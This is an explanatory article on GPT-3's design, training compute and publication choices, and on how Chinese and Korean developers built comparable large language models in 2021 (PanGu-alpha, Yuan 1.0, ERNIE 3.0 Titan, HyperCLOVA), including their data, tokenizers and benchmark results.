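# Language models that rivalled GPT-3 in 2021 and how fast they followed

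## GPT-3 and the 2020 recipe for building large language models

GPT-3 is a large language model from the American AI company OpenAI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it in late May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), about ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Over the next eighteen months or so, Alphabet's London laboratory DeepMind, Microsoft together with the chip maker NVIDIA, the Chinese company Huawei, the South Korean company Naver and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs all announced models of similar size or larger. The volunteer group EleutherAI released smaller ones that anyone could download. How fast they followed depended partly on how much OpenAI had published. OpenAI kept the model itself, but it disclosed the design in detail, the amount of training text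 and a theory of how to use a computing budget.

### How the model works

A language model assigns probabilities to text. GPT-3 is autoregressive, meaning that it works from left to right, one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. GPT-3 uses the same vocabulary as its predecessor GPT-2, about 50,000 tokens, and a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average.

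The network doing this is a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a second operation then transforms each list on its own. After the last layer, the list for the most recent token is used to compute the probabilities for the next token. GPT-3 differed from its predecessor, GPT-2, mostly in size. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the two as the same kind of transformer apart from GPT-3's attention patterns.

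Nearly all the parameters are in the matrices that the layers multiply those lists by. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each list is 12,288 numbers long. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates the number of parameters in the layers as 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of each list. For GPT-3, that gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 174 billion. Most of the remaining parameters are in the tables that convert tokens and positions into numbers.

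Before training, the model's parameters are random and its output is gibberish. Training feeds the model real text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and slightly adjusts every parameter to make that token more probable. The error measure, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. People don't have to label the data, because the text already contains each next token.

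GPT-3 is a dense model: it uses all its parameters on every token. The alternative is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. Sparse models had already reached 100 billion parameters before GPT-3, as Brown and colleagues acknowledged, but each used only a small fraction of them at a time. So the record GPT-3 broke was the one for dense models, which had gone from 1.5 billion parameters (GPT-2, in 2019) through 8 and 11 billion to 17 billion (Microsoft's Turing-NLG, early in 2020). The AI Index (2021), a yearly survey of the field, still called it the largest known dense language model the following March. (Confusingly, some of GPT-3's layers use "sparse attention". This limits which earlier tokens a token can draw on. All the parameters stay in use, so the model still counts as dense.)

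### Tokens and training compute

The cost of training depends on two numbers, the parameters N and the training tokens D. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so four more. The total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

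OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, something like 210 billion words. That gives

6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues calculated 3.14 × 10²³ operations because they used the unrounded parameter count, 174.6 billion. Both numbers leave out part of the computation for attention, which they estimated is usually under 10% of the total. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need 3,640 days to train GPT-3. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, had taken about a tenth as many operations.

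The formula uses only a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, so anyone can apply it to a rival for which both are published. Parameter count alone can mislead, because a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens has had only a third of GPT-3's training.

GPT-3's training text came from five sources, which OpenAI weighted by quality rather than size. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix, a set called WebText2 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3%. The sources' sizes were much more uneven, with 410 billion tokens in Common Crawl, 19 billion in WebText2 and only 3 billion in Wikipedia. Training therefore went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, WebText2 almost three times, and the smaller book collection (12 billion tokens) about twice, but did not get through the larger one (55 billion tokens)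 even once.

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, most of them low quality. OpenAI cut it from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. It trained a simple classifier to tell curated writing from raw web pages, favoured the pages that scored well, and removed near-duplicates. WebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. The five sources together held about 500 billion tokens, so OpenAI still had text left when it stopped training at 300 billion, including more than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

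When OpenAI found a bug in its data filtering after training GPT-3, retraining the model was too expensive even for OpenAI. The developers had tried to remove passages from the training text that also appeared in the tests they planned to use, but the bug let some through. They instead measured the effect, found it small on most tests, and marked or dropped the doubtful results.

### What few-shot prompting added

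Before GPT-3, the usual way to use a language model was to fine-tune it by training it further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task, so every new task needed a new dataset. Brown and colleagues instead put the examples in the model's input. For translation, the input might hold a few dozen English sentences, each with its French version, followed by one more English sentence, which the model translates by continuing the text. The model's parameters do not change. This is called few-shot prompting when the input contains several examples, one-shot when it contains one, and zero-shot when it contains only an instruction. GPT-3's input holds up to 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples.

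LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, shows why examples help. Without them, a model can't tell that exactly one word is missing, so it also gives probability to longer continuations. A few completed examples make the format clear. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples (zero-shot), 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several (few-shot), compared with a previous best of 68.0%. But few-shot examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points. The paper's main finding was that the technique depended on scale. Across the eight models OpenAI trained, from 125 million parameters up, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores tended to widen with size. The effect of scale was starkest in arithmetic, where GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right and the 13-billion-parameter version got under 10%.

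GPT-3's results were uneven, which matters when judging whether a rival matched it. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 when given 32 examples per task. That was slightly above the 69.0 of a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a 2018 Google model with a few hundred million parameters, and far below the 89.0 of the best fine-tuned system. On one of the eight tasks, judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance. But on trivia questions it beat fine-tuned models that also had no documents to consult. About 80 Americans who tried to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, compared with 86% for articles from a deliberately bad model.

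Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples it is given or only recognises one it met in training. They suspected that the answer varies by task, since GPT-3 seems to learn to unscramble invented anagrams from the examples, while its ability to translate must come from training. Most contemporaries were struck more by the fact that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models (2021)* summarises a workshop where participants found this remarkable.

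### The advice of January 2020

OpenAI had reason to expect this. Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them also at OpenAI, had published loss measurements for a large set of small transformers. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The loss fell smoothly as models and datasets grew. Doubling the parameters, with enough text, cut the loss by about 5% across many orders of magnitude. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep and narrow or shallow and wide, hardly mattered within reasonable limits.

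The practical question was how to divide a fixed amount of compute. For a given C, a bigger model means fewer tokens, since 6 × N × D has to stay the same. Too small a model runs out of capacity, and too big a one stops before it has had much training. Somewhere between them lies the size with the lowest loss, and Kaplan and colleagues traced how it moves as the budget grows:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

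"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" suggested that "big models may be more important than big data" and recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model and only a little into more text. With ten times the compute, the model should grow about fivefold and the text about twofold. With a thousand times the compute, the paper's exponents give a model about 155 times larger and only six or seven times as much text. The paper recommended training a very large model and stopping well before it finished improving, because it found that large models get more out of each token. It calculated that this would reach the same loss as the usual practice of training nearly to the end, with 2.7 times the parameters and 65% less compute.

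Brown and colleagues cited this work as their basis for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used about as much compute as Facebook's RoBERTa-Large, which had 355 million parameters but was trained on 2 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. Taken at face value, though, the fitted formula called for a model of perhaps 300 to 500 billion parameters at GPT-3's compute, depending on how one corrects for batch size (the amount of text the model processes between adjustments), so a reader in 2020 could fairly conclude that GPT-3's 175 billion was on the modest side.

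Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory behind their curves and that, without one, it was hard to know when to trust them. Their equations also contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, by a very rough estimate, and GPT-3 used more than a third of that. GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than any model in their experiments, yet its loss was almost exactly what the trend predicted. This confirmed that more compute brings a lower loss, but it was much weaker support for their advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. OpenAI had trained all eight model sizes on the same 300 billion tokens, so it had no smaller model with GPT-3's compute and more text to compare against. DeepMind later ran that kind of comparison, and Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*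 that size and text should grow in equal proportion.

### What OpenAI published, kept and sold

The paper gave nearly everything an engineer would want to know about the design. It lists the hyperparameters (settings that developers fix before training) for all eight model sizes: layers, width, batch size, learning rate and how it changes during training. It also gives the data mix above, describes the filtering, and reports scores for every model size on dozens of tests. *Publication decisions for large language models*, a set of case studies of GPT-3 and its followers, speculates that OpenAI shared these details because they make results credible and help to attract researchers, who like their work to be reproducible. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, an overview of those case studies, estimates that the paper came out about four months later than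 it could have.

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training code, its dataset or its weights, the trained parameter values needed to run the model. In the paper, it barely described the two book collections in the dataset, "Books1" and "Books2". It reported using NVIDIA V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster, but not how many or for how long. The public code repository, OpenAI's *GPT-3* (2020), provided almost none of this information. It held sample outputs, the arithmetic and word-scrambling tests, and some statistics on the training text.

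OpenAI gave outsiders access to the model through an API, which it announced on 11 June 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). A customer's program sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation. The API opened as a private beta that people had to request to join, and it was free for two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the models openly: it wanted the revenue, models this large were too expensive for most people to run, and it could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not take back released weights. OpenAI reviewed each application built on the API before letting it go live.

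Far more people applied to use the API than OpenAI could admit. OpenAI (2020) reported that it had received tens of thousands of applications by 22 September 2020, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Researchers outside the two companies could test the models only from the outside, even if they got into the beta. OpenAI also said it was constantly upgrading the models, so scores from the API might not match those in the paper. Anyone who wanted to look inside a model of this size, or to build on one without OpenAI's permission, had to train their own. The waiting list lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) opened the API to developers in supported countries.

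## Developers' reports from China: PanGu-alpha, Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Developers in China had reason to train their own large models rather than wait for access to GPT-3, which had learned mostly from English text. OpenAI also did not offer its API in China, which Ding and Xiao (2023) describe in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* as a source of anxiety there. Huawei published a 207-billion-parameter Chinese model in April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. The server maker Inspur followed in October with 245 billion parameters, and the search company Baidu in December with 260 billion. All three models are dense and larger than GPT-3, but Huawei's was trained with about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and Inspur's with about five-sixths. Baidu did not publish enough information to calculate the training compute for its model.

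### The design of PanGu-α

Huawei built PanGu-α with Peking University, the start-up Recurrent AI and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-sponsored institute in Shenzhen. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a left-to-right transformer much like GPT-3, though shallower and wider. Its 64 layers and width of 16,384 give 206 billion parameters by Kaplan and colleagues' approximation.

The one real change is an extra "query layer" on top. In attention, each token's list produces a query, which the model compares with the earlier tokens to determine how much to take from each. In PanGu-α's top layer, the query that leads to the next prediction comes from a learned vector that stands for the position to be predicted, rather than from the latest token as in an ordinary transformer. Zeng and colleagues report no comparison with and without this layer, so it's unclear whether the layer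 helped.

Finding enough good Chinese text was a bigger problem than designing the model. Zeng and colleagues knew of only three Chinese collections above 100 gigabytes, and none was much larger than 300 gigabytes. They gathered nearly 80 terabytes of raw material and cut it to 1.1 terabytes, of which 65% came from Common Crawl and 27% from e-books. Simple rules removed pages with under 150 characters or with less than 60% Chinese characters. Further filters removed spam, documents with more than three words from a list of 724 "sensitive" words, and pages that scored badly on a quality classifier like OpenAI's. To choose the thresholds, the team trained a 350-million-parameter model on a sample after each round of cleaning and preferred the rules that produced the better model.

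### Spreading one model over 2,048 chips

Storing PanGu-α's parameters takes about 750 gigabytes, and training takes several times more. A single AI chip held 30 to 40. Huawei therefore spread the work over 2,048 of its own Ascend 910 processors, using its own software framework, MindSpore, which combines five techniques:

- In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different pieces of text and then pool their adjustments.
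- Op-level model parallelism splits each large matrix multiplication among several chips.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line.
- Training also needs running statistics for every parameter. In optimizer parallelism, the copies divide these among themselves, so that each no longer has to store the full set.
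- Rematerialization means throwing away intermediate results and computing them again when they are needed. (This isn't parallelism in the usual sense. It costs extra arithmetic and saves memory.)

Huawei divided the 64 layers into 16 groups of four and spread each group over eight chips. One copy of the model occupied 128 chips, and the cluster held 16 copies. The eight chips that shared a group's multiplications had to exchange data constantly, so Huawei put them in the same server, where the connections are fastest. Halfway through the 260,000 training steps, Huawei moved half the chips to other experiments and finished training on the remaining 1,024.

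### What Huawei tested

Zeng and colleagues trained three sizes of PanGu-α and measured each one's perplexity on a sample of web text. Perplexity expresses a model's loss as a number of choices, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell from 19.33 for the 2.6-billion-parameter model to 17.69 for the 13-billion one and 15.59 for the 207-billion one, so the largest model predicted the text best.

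The largest model's lead probably came partly from its training text. Common Crawl made up 63% of its training mix but only 10% of the smaller models', and the test sample also came from Common Crawl. These perplexities can't be compared with GPT-3's, because the language and token vocabulary are different.

The few-shot results cover only the two smaller PanGu-alpha models. The 2.6-billion-parameter model beat CPM, an earlier Chinese model of the same size, on 14 of 16 tasks. The 13-billion-parameter model scored about three points higher on average than the 2.6-billion one. It got 31% of factual questions exactly right, compared with 24% for the smaller model, but was worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

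Zeng and colleagues published samples of the 207-billion-parameter model's couplets, news summaries, game dialogue and fiction. They reported that roughly 90% of outputs in its best genres were acceptable, but did not say who judged them or how many there were. They also acknowledged that its longer answers contained irrelevant and illogical sentences. Its answer to a question about how to train a cat included advice to find the cat a good owner and brush its teeth.

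The paper has no benchmark score for the one model of GPT-3's size, and no comparison with GPT-3 at any size. Outsiders could not easily run the missing tests themselves. Huawei released its parallel-training software, but *Psy-LLM* (2023), a paper on using language models in mental health services, lists the largest PanGu-α as the only version that was not open source.

### Forty billion tokens or 318 billion?

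How far PanGu-α fell short of GPT-3 depends on how much text Huawei trained it on. Zeng and colleagues never state the total in words. Outside estimates of its training compute are around 5 × 10²² FLOP. Dividing that compute by 6 × 207 billion parameters gives about 40 billion tokens of training text.

A table in the paper seems to contradict this. For each source of text, it lists the number of tokens and how many times training went through them:

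| Source | Tokens (billions) | Passes | Product (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 176.2 | 0.85 | 150 |
| Public datasets | 25.8 | 3.65 | 94 |
| News | 19.8 | 2.2 | 44 |
| Encyclopedias | 5.8 | 3 | 17 |
| E-books | 30.9 | 0.41 | 13 |

The products add up to about 318 billion tokens, slightly more than GPT-3's 300 billion. On that reading, training PanGu-α took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter more than GPT-3.

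But the table's pass counts are inconsistent with the share of the training mix it gives for each source. The figures for public datasets (10.23% of the mix and 3.65 passes) imply a training run of 920 billion tokens, while those for e-books (12.23% and 0.41 passes) imply that the same run was 104 billion. The pass counts are therefore weak evidence.

The number of training steps doesn't show which token count is right either, because the paper gives no batch size for the largest model. Each sequence was 1,024 tokens long, so 40 billion tokens would need about 150 sequences per step and 318 billion about 1,200, and both are plausible batch sizes.

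The lower figure presumably comes from the paper's graph of training loss, which has tokens along its horizontal axis. Ding and Xiao cite the paper when they write that Huawei stopped training after 40 billion tokens. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), the report on Inspur's model, puts PanGu-α's compute at 796.3 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day). Working backwards through the formula printed beside that number gives 42 or 43 billion tokens. Ding and Xiao repeat the 796, so the two readings are probably not independent. Still, Inspur's researchers were direct competitors who had read the paper closely, and the lower figure fits Zeng and colleagues' own account that the loss was still falling at the end of training and that the models were "still under-trained".

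The more likely figure is therefore about 40 billion tokens. The column of passes may describe a longer run that Huawei planned but cut short, though that is a guess. At 40 billion tokens, PanGu-α had about 0.2 training tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. Huawei used less than a sixth of the text it had cleaned.

### Yuan 1.0: more training, little sign of a gain

Inspur came much closer to matching GPT-3's training. Wu and colleagues trained Yuan 1.0 on 180 billion tokens with 2,128 GPUs. They filtered 866 terabytes of Common Crawl down to 4.2 terabytes and added books, news and encyclopedias, for a total of 5 terabytes of Chinese text, enough to train the model without repeating any of it.

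Inspur also chose the model's shape to suit the hardware. Extra layers lengthen the pipeline, and chips in a long pipeline spend more time idle, waiting for results from the chips before them. Wider layers give each chip more arithmetic to do per exchange of data. Yuan 1.0 therefore has 76 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96, and a width of 16,384, the same as PanGu-α's. Kaplan and colleagues had found that shape hardly affects the loss, so Inspur risked little by choosing a shape for speed. The GPUs ran at 45% of their theoretical peak speed.

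Yuan 1.0 used about 15% less training compute than GPT-3 when both are counted the same way. Wu and colleagues reported 4,095 petaflop/s-days, more than GPT-3's 3,640, and Ding and Xiao cite this as a case of a Chinese model surpassing GPT-3. But Inspur used rematerialization, which repeats part of the calculation, and counted the repeats, so its formula multiplies parameters and tokens by 8 instead of the usual 6. With a factor of 6, Yuan 1.0's total is about 3,070 petaflop/s-days, or 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still five times PanGu-α's.

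The same table in the Yuan paper gives training losses of 1.64 for Yuan 1.0, 1.73 for GPT-3 and 2.49 for PanGu-α. These losses cannot be used to rank the models, because loss depends on the text and on how each developer splits it into tokens.

Inspur's test results need a similar correction. On WebQA, a set of factual questions, Yuan 1.0 scored 40.5 and the model listed as PanGu-α scored 9.8. But the scores listed for PanGu-α match those Zeng and colleagues had published for their 13-billion-parameter version, so Inspur was comparing Yuan 1.0 with a model about a nineteenth of its size. The other competitor, Baidu's earlier ERNIE 3.0, scored 30.7 with 10 billion parameters.

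Inspur's own smaller model is the more telling comparison. Wu and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter Yuan, on 300 billion tokens, and it was this size that topped the public rankings on two collections of Chinese tasks, ZeroCLUE and FewCLUE. On three ZeroCLUE tasks the paper gives zero-shot scores for both sizes:

| Task | Yuan 13B | Yuan 245B |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews: positive or negative | 88.1 | 86.9 |
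| Topic of a news headline | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| Subject of a scientific text | 47.5 | 48.0 |

Having nineteen times the parameters barely improved results on these three classification tasks. They are a narrow sample, though, and the larger model may have been much better at writing. Wu and colleagues asked people to tell its poems, couplets, news, stories and dialogues from human ones. The answers in the 83 valid questionnaires were right 49% of the time, about what guessing would give. In OpenAI's similar test of GPT-3's news articles, people were right 52% of the time. But Inspur's test used only 24 generated texts, and the model's texts became repetitive after about 1,000 characters.

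### ERNIE 3.0 Titan: results from an unfinished model

Baidu designed its model differently from GPT-3. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes one large shared network with two small ones on top. One small network generates text from left to right, and the other, meant for tasks such as classification, uses the context on both sides of each word. Besides predicting text, the model learned to fill in hidden phrases, put shuffled sentences back in order, and recover missing relations from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as linked pairs. Baidu also trained it to tell genuine paragraphs from machine-written ones, so that it could rank its own outputs, and to follow labels for genre, topic, sentiment and length.

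Baidu also chose its model's shape to suit its hardware. It found that with wider layers the output table would no longer fit on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte chips, so it kept GPT-3's width of 12,288. It used only 48 layers and made the second operation in each layer four times as large as usual. These larger operations contain most of the model's 260 billion parameters.

Sun and colleagues name the chips (NVIDIA V100s at Baidu and Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Laboratory) and a 4-terabyte Chinese corpus, but don't give the number of training tokens. They say training GPT-3 would take 28 days on 2,048 V100s, but Ding and Xiao treat this as Titan's training compute. Ding and Xiao's table gives Titan a figure less than a seventh as large. Neither figure is a sound basis for comparing Titan with GPT-3.

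ERNIE 3.0 Titan was still in training when Sun and colleagues tested it, and they call it an "insufficiently pre-trained model". They still report new records on 68 datasets. After fine-tuning, it often beat the 10-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0 by only a fraction of a point. Their "few-shot" tests also adjusted the model's parameters, which few-shot prompting does not do. The zero-shot gains were larger, with accuracy on one fill-in-the-blank test rising from 57% to 75%.

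GPT-3 appears only once in these results, on a subset of a Chinese question-answering test, where it scored 14.8% and Titan scored 22.8%. ERNIE 3.0, with 10 billion parameters, scored 18.3%, and CPM, with 2.6 billion, scored 13.5%. GPT-3 barely beat CPM despite being 67 times its size, so its score mostly reflects how little Chinese it had learned. The comparison can't show that Titan was as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English.

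### Companies, universities and state laboratories

Ding and Xiao studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, including image models, and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories. They found that the state was much more closely involved in the work than in the West. Chinese governments had traditionally funded research through grants, but three state-sponsored institutes now brought companies and universities together, and often supplied computing power or built models themselves. These were Peng Cheng Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which announced the Wu Dao 2.0 models in 2021. PanGu-α and Titan fit this pattern. Yuan 1.0 doesn't obviously fit it, since Inspur's researchers published alone.

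Ding and Xiao judged that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones, partly because parameter counts can serve as a rough proxy for performance. PanGu-α shows why that proxy fails. Ding and Xiao also write that PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 both appeared within a year of GPT-3, but Yuan 1.0 appeared more than sixteen months after it.

Only three of the 26 projects explicitly reported training without NVIDIA chips, so Huawei's all-domestic effort was unusual. Like Huawei, Alibaba shortened a training run. It had planned to train PLUG, a 27-billion-parameter model, for 120 days on 128 NVIDIA A100s, but cut this to 35 days. Some later Chinese developers trained smaller models on far more data. According to *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023), the Baichuan 2 models of 2023 had only 7 and 13 billion parameters but 2.6 trillion training tokens, about 65 times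 as many as PanGu-α.

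## Naver's reports on HyperCLOVA, the first Korean model at this scale

Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, used the name HyperCLOVA for two models that are easy to confuse. On 25 May 2021, almost exactly a year after the GPT-3 paper, it announced a Korean model with 204 billion parameters. Naver's press release describes the training text and the computer, but has no test results. In September, Naver's researchers documented a smaller model, with 82 billion parameters, in a full paper. Nearly all the public evidence about HyperCLOVA comes from that paper, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, and so concerns a model less than half the size of GPT-3. (The name also covers a Japanese model that Naver developed with the messaging company LINE, as LINE (2021) announced that July.)

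It isn't clear what Naver did with the larger model. In an overview titled *네이버 AI플랫폼 CLOVA 그리고 초대규모 AI HyperCLOVA*, Naver researchers Ha, Park and colleagues (2021) mention models of up to 205 billion parameters, but the ones they list as already running in Naver's search and shopping services have 39 and 82 billion.

### Why Naver wanted its own model

GPT-3 was of little use in Korean. About 93% of its training text was English and less than 0.02% was Korean, counted by characters. Naver also made a political argument for "AI sovereignty", its press release's term for Korea not depending on foreign companies' models. Kim and colleagues also wanted to study models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had thoroughly analysed its models at those two sizes but trained none in between, and models in that range are cheaper to run in a product than the 175-billion-parameter one.

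According to Ha and colleagues, Naver began work on HyperCLOVA in September 2020, about three months after the GPT-3 paper. In October, Lee reported in *Naver Builds Supercomputer... Strengthening AI Technology Competitiveness* that the company was building a 700-petaflop supercomputer and aimed to surpass GPT-3 in Korean and Japanese.

### A corpus from blogs and forums

Huawei had struggled to find enough good Chinese text. Naver had an easier time, because it runs the sites where many Koreans write. Its corpus held 561.8 billion tokens, 97% of them Korean:

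| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 273.6 | 49% |
| Online communities ("cafes") | 83.3 | 15% |
| News | 73.8 | 13% |
| Comments | 41.1 | 7% |
| Knowledge iN, a question-and-answer site | 27.3 | 5% |
| Datasets from the National Institute of Korean Language | 6.0 | 1% |
| English and Japanese Wikipedia | 5.2 | 1% |
| Other | 51.5 | 9% |

Korean Wikipedia supplied only 0.04% of HyperCLOVA's training data, or roughly 0.2 billion tokens, compared with the 3 billion that OpenAI got from English Wikipedia. A Korean developer without Naver's blogs and forums would have had far less text to train on.

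Naver filtered this text with a quality classifier like OpenAI's, using encyclopedia articles as the good examples. It also removed duplicates, advertisements and pages full of swearing. Product reviews were often padded with repeated phrases, which Kim and colleagues attributed to a rule on review length. From Knowledge iN, Naver kept only answers accepted by the person asking or written by certified experts such as doctors and lawyers, and it dropped accepted answers from users with a poor reputation score. It masked phone numbers, bank account numbers and similar details but kept parts that don't identify anyone, such as the age and sex encoded in a Korean resident registration number.

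### Cutting Korean words into tokens

GPT-3's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, uses byte-level byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. It works well for English, where each letter takes up one byte, but a Korean character represents a whole syllable and takes up three bytes, so a token can end in the middle of a character.

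Korean grammar adds another difficulty because it attaches particles to nouns and endings to verbs, where English would often use separate words or word order. One of the user questions in the paper is 비행기는 누가 만들었어, "Who made the airplane?" The first word consists of 비행기 (airplane) and 는, which marks the topic. The last consists of 만들 (make), 었 (past tense) and 어 (an informal ending). In another sentence, the word for airplane might appear as 비행기가 or 비행기를, depending on its grammatical role. A tokenizer based only on frequency may store these forms as unrelated tokens or split them in places that don't match units of meaning.

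Naver therefore first ran a morpheme analyser, a program that splits words into their smallest meaningful parts. Byte-pair encoding then worked only inside those parts, so no token could span a noun and its particle. To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues compared 1.3-billion-parameter models with three tokenizers: their own, the ordinary byte-level one, and an older kind that starts from whole characters. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human one.

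| Test | Naver's tokenizer | Byte-level | Character-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (exact answers, %) | 55.3 | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| Topic of a news headline (F1) | 58.7 | 48.3 | 23.9 |
| Sentence similarity (F1) | 60.9 | 60.5 | 59.8 |
| English to Korean (BLEU) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Korean to English (BLEU) | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

F1 is a score out of 100 that balances missed answers against wrong ones. The gain over byte-level encoding was large for headlines, solid for reading comprehension and negligible for sentence similarity and translation into Korean. Translation into English got slightly worse. The character-level tokenizer did so badly on headlines partly because its vocabulary lacked some characters, such as 젝, without which the model couldn't read 프로젝트 ("project").

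So the tokenizer helped, at least at this model size. Naver didn't repeat the comparison with larger models because of the cost, and a larger model might learn to handle badly split text without it.

### Few-shot results by size

The models closely copy GPT-3's design. The 82-billion-parameter model has 64 layers and a width of 10,240. Naver trained it with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's public software for splitting a model across chips. Kim and colleagues trained eight sizes and gave each the same prompts, with 70 worked examples for film reviews and headlines, 40 for sentence similarity and four for reading comprehension and translation. The bottom row of the table gives the scores of much smaller models that other researchers had trained specifically for each task.

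| Parameters | Film reviews (accuracy, %) | Reading comprehension (F1) | Headline topics (F1) | Sentence similarity (F1) | English to Korean (BLEU) | Korean to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 million | 73.1 | 23.9 | 29.0 | 59.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 83.9 | 73.0 | 58.7 | 60.9 | 20.0 | 3.8 |
| 13 billion | 87.9 | 82.1 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 27.8 | 7.9 |
| 39 billion | 88.0 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 61.6 | 31.0 | 9.2 |
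| 82 billion | 88.2 | 84.9 | 72.7 | 65.1 | 31.8 | 10.4 |
| Task-specific models | 89.7 | 86.7 | 82.6 | 75.9 | 40.4 | 40.3 |

Scores mostly rise with model size, but much of the improvement comes at the smaller sizes. Going from 13 to 82 billion parameters added 0.3 points on film reviews, less than the variation between sets of examples. It added about five points each on headlines and sentence similarity.

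The 82-billion-parameter model scored below the task-specific models on all six tests. The paper's abstract calls these results state of the art, but that claim covers only models that work from a prompt, and there were hardly any others in Korean. HyperCLOVA is more impressive for how little labelled data it needed. The task-specific model for film reviews had learned from 150,000 labelled reviews. A similar model trained on only 70 was right 57% of the time, barely better than chance, while HyperCLOVA reached 88% with 70 reviews in its prompt.

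Translation from Korean into English was very poor, scoring 10.4 BLEU against 31.8 in the other direction. The dedicated translation model scored about 40 both ways, so English isn't inherently the harder target here. Kim and colleagues suspect that the corpus had too little English, about 2%. That seems right. The model had evidently been trained on enough English to translate it into Korean, but not enough to write it well.

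Kim and colleagues also tried p-tuning, which leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network to produce better inputs for it. With p-tuning, the 39-billion-parameter model classified 93.0% of film reviews correctly, better than any of the fine-tuned models in the comparison, and the 13-billion-parameter model classified 91.7% correctly. On this task, p-tuning improved accuracy far more than a sixfold increase in parameters did. But it requires tracing errors back through the model to its input, which OpenAI's customers could not do with GPT-3.

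None of these tests includes GPT-3, in Korean or English. They show that OpenAI's method worked in another language, but not that HyperCLOVA matched GPT-3 on benchmarks.

### How much training the two models got

The scores above come from models trained on 150 billion tokens, half of GPT-3's total. For the 82-billion model the usual formula gives

6 × 82 × 10⁹ × 150 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.4 × 10²² FLOP

or a bit less than a quarter of GPT-3's compute. Kim and colleagues also report that this run took 13.4 days on 1,024 NVIDIA A100 chips, which makes it possible to check the numbers against each other. The run lasted about 1.16 million seconds, so each chip performed

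7.4 × 10²² ÷ (1,024 × 1.16 × 10⁶) ≈ 62 trillion operations a second

An A100's theoretical peak for this kind of arithmetic is 312 trillion operations a second, so Naver got about 20% of the peak, which is low but believable. Inspur reported 45% for Yuan 1.0, probably counting the calculations that its chips repeated to save memory. If Naver's chips repeated calculations in the same way, counting them would raise its figure to about 27%.

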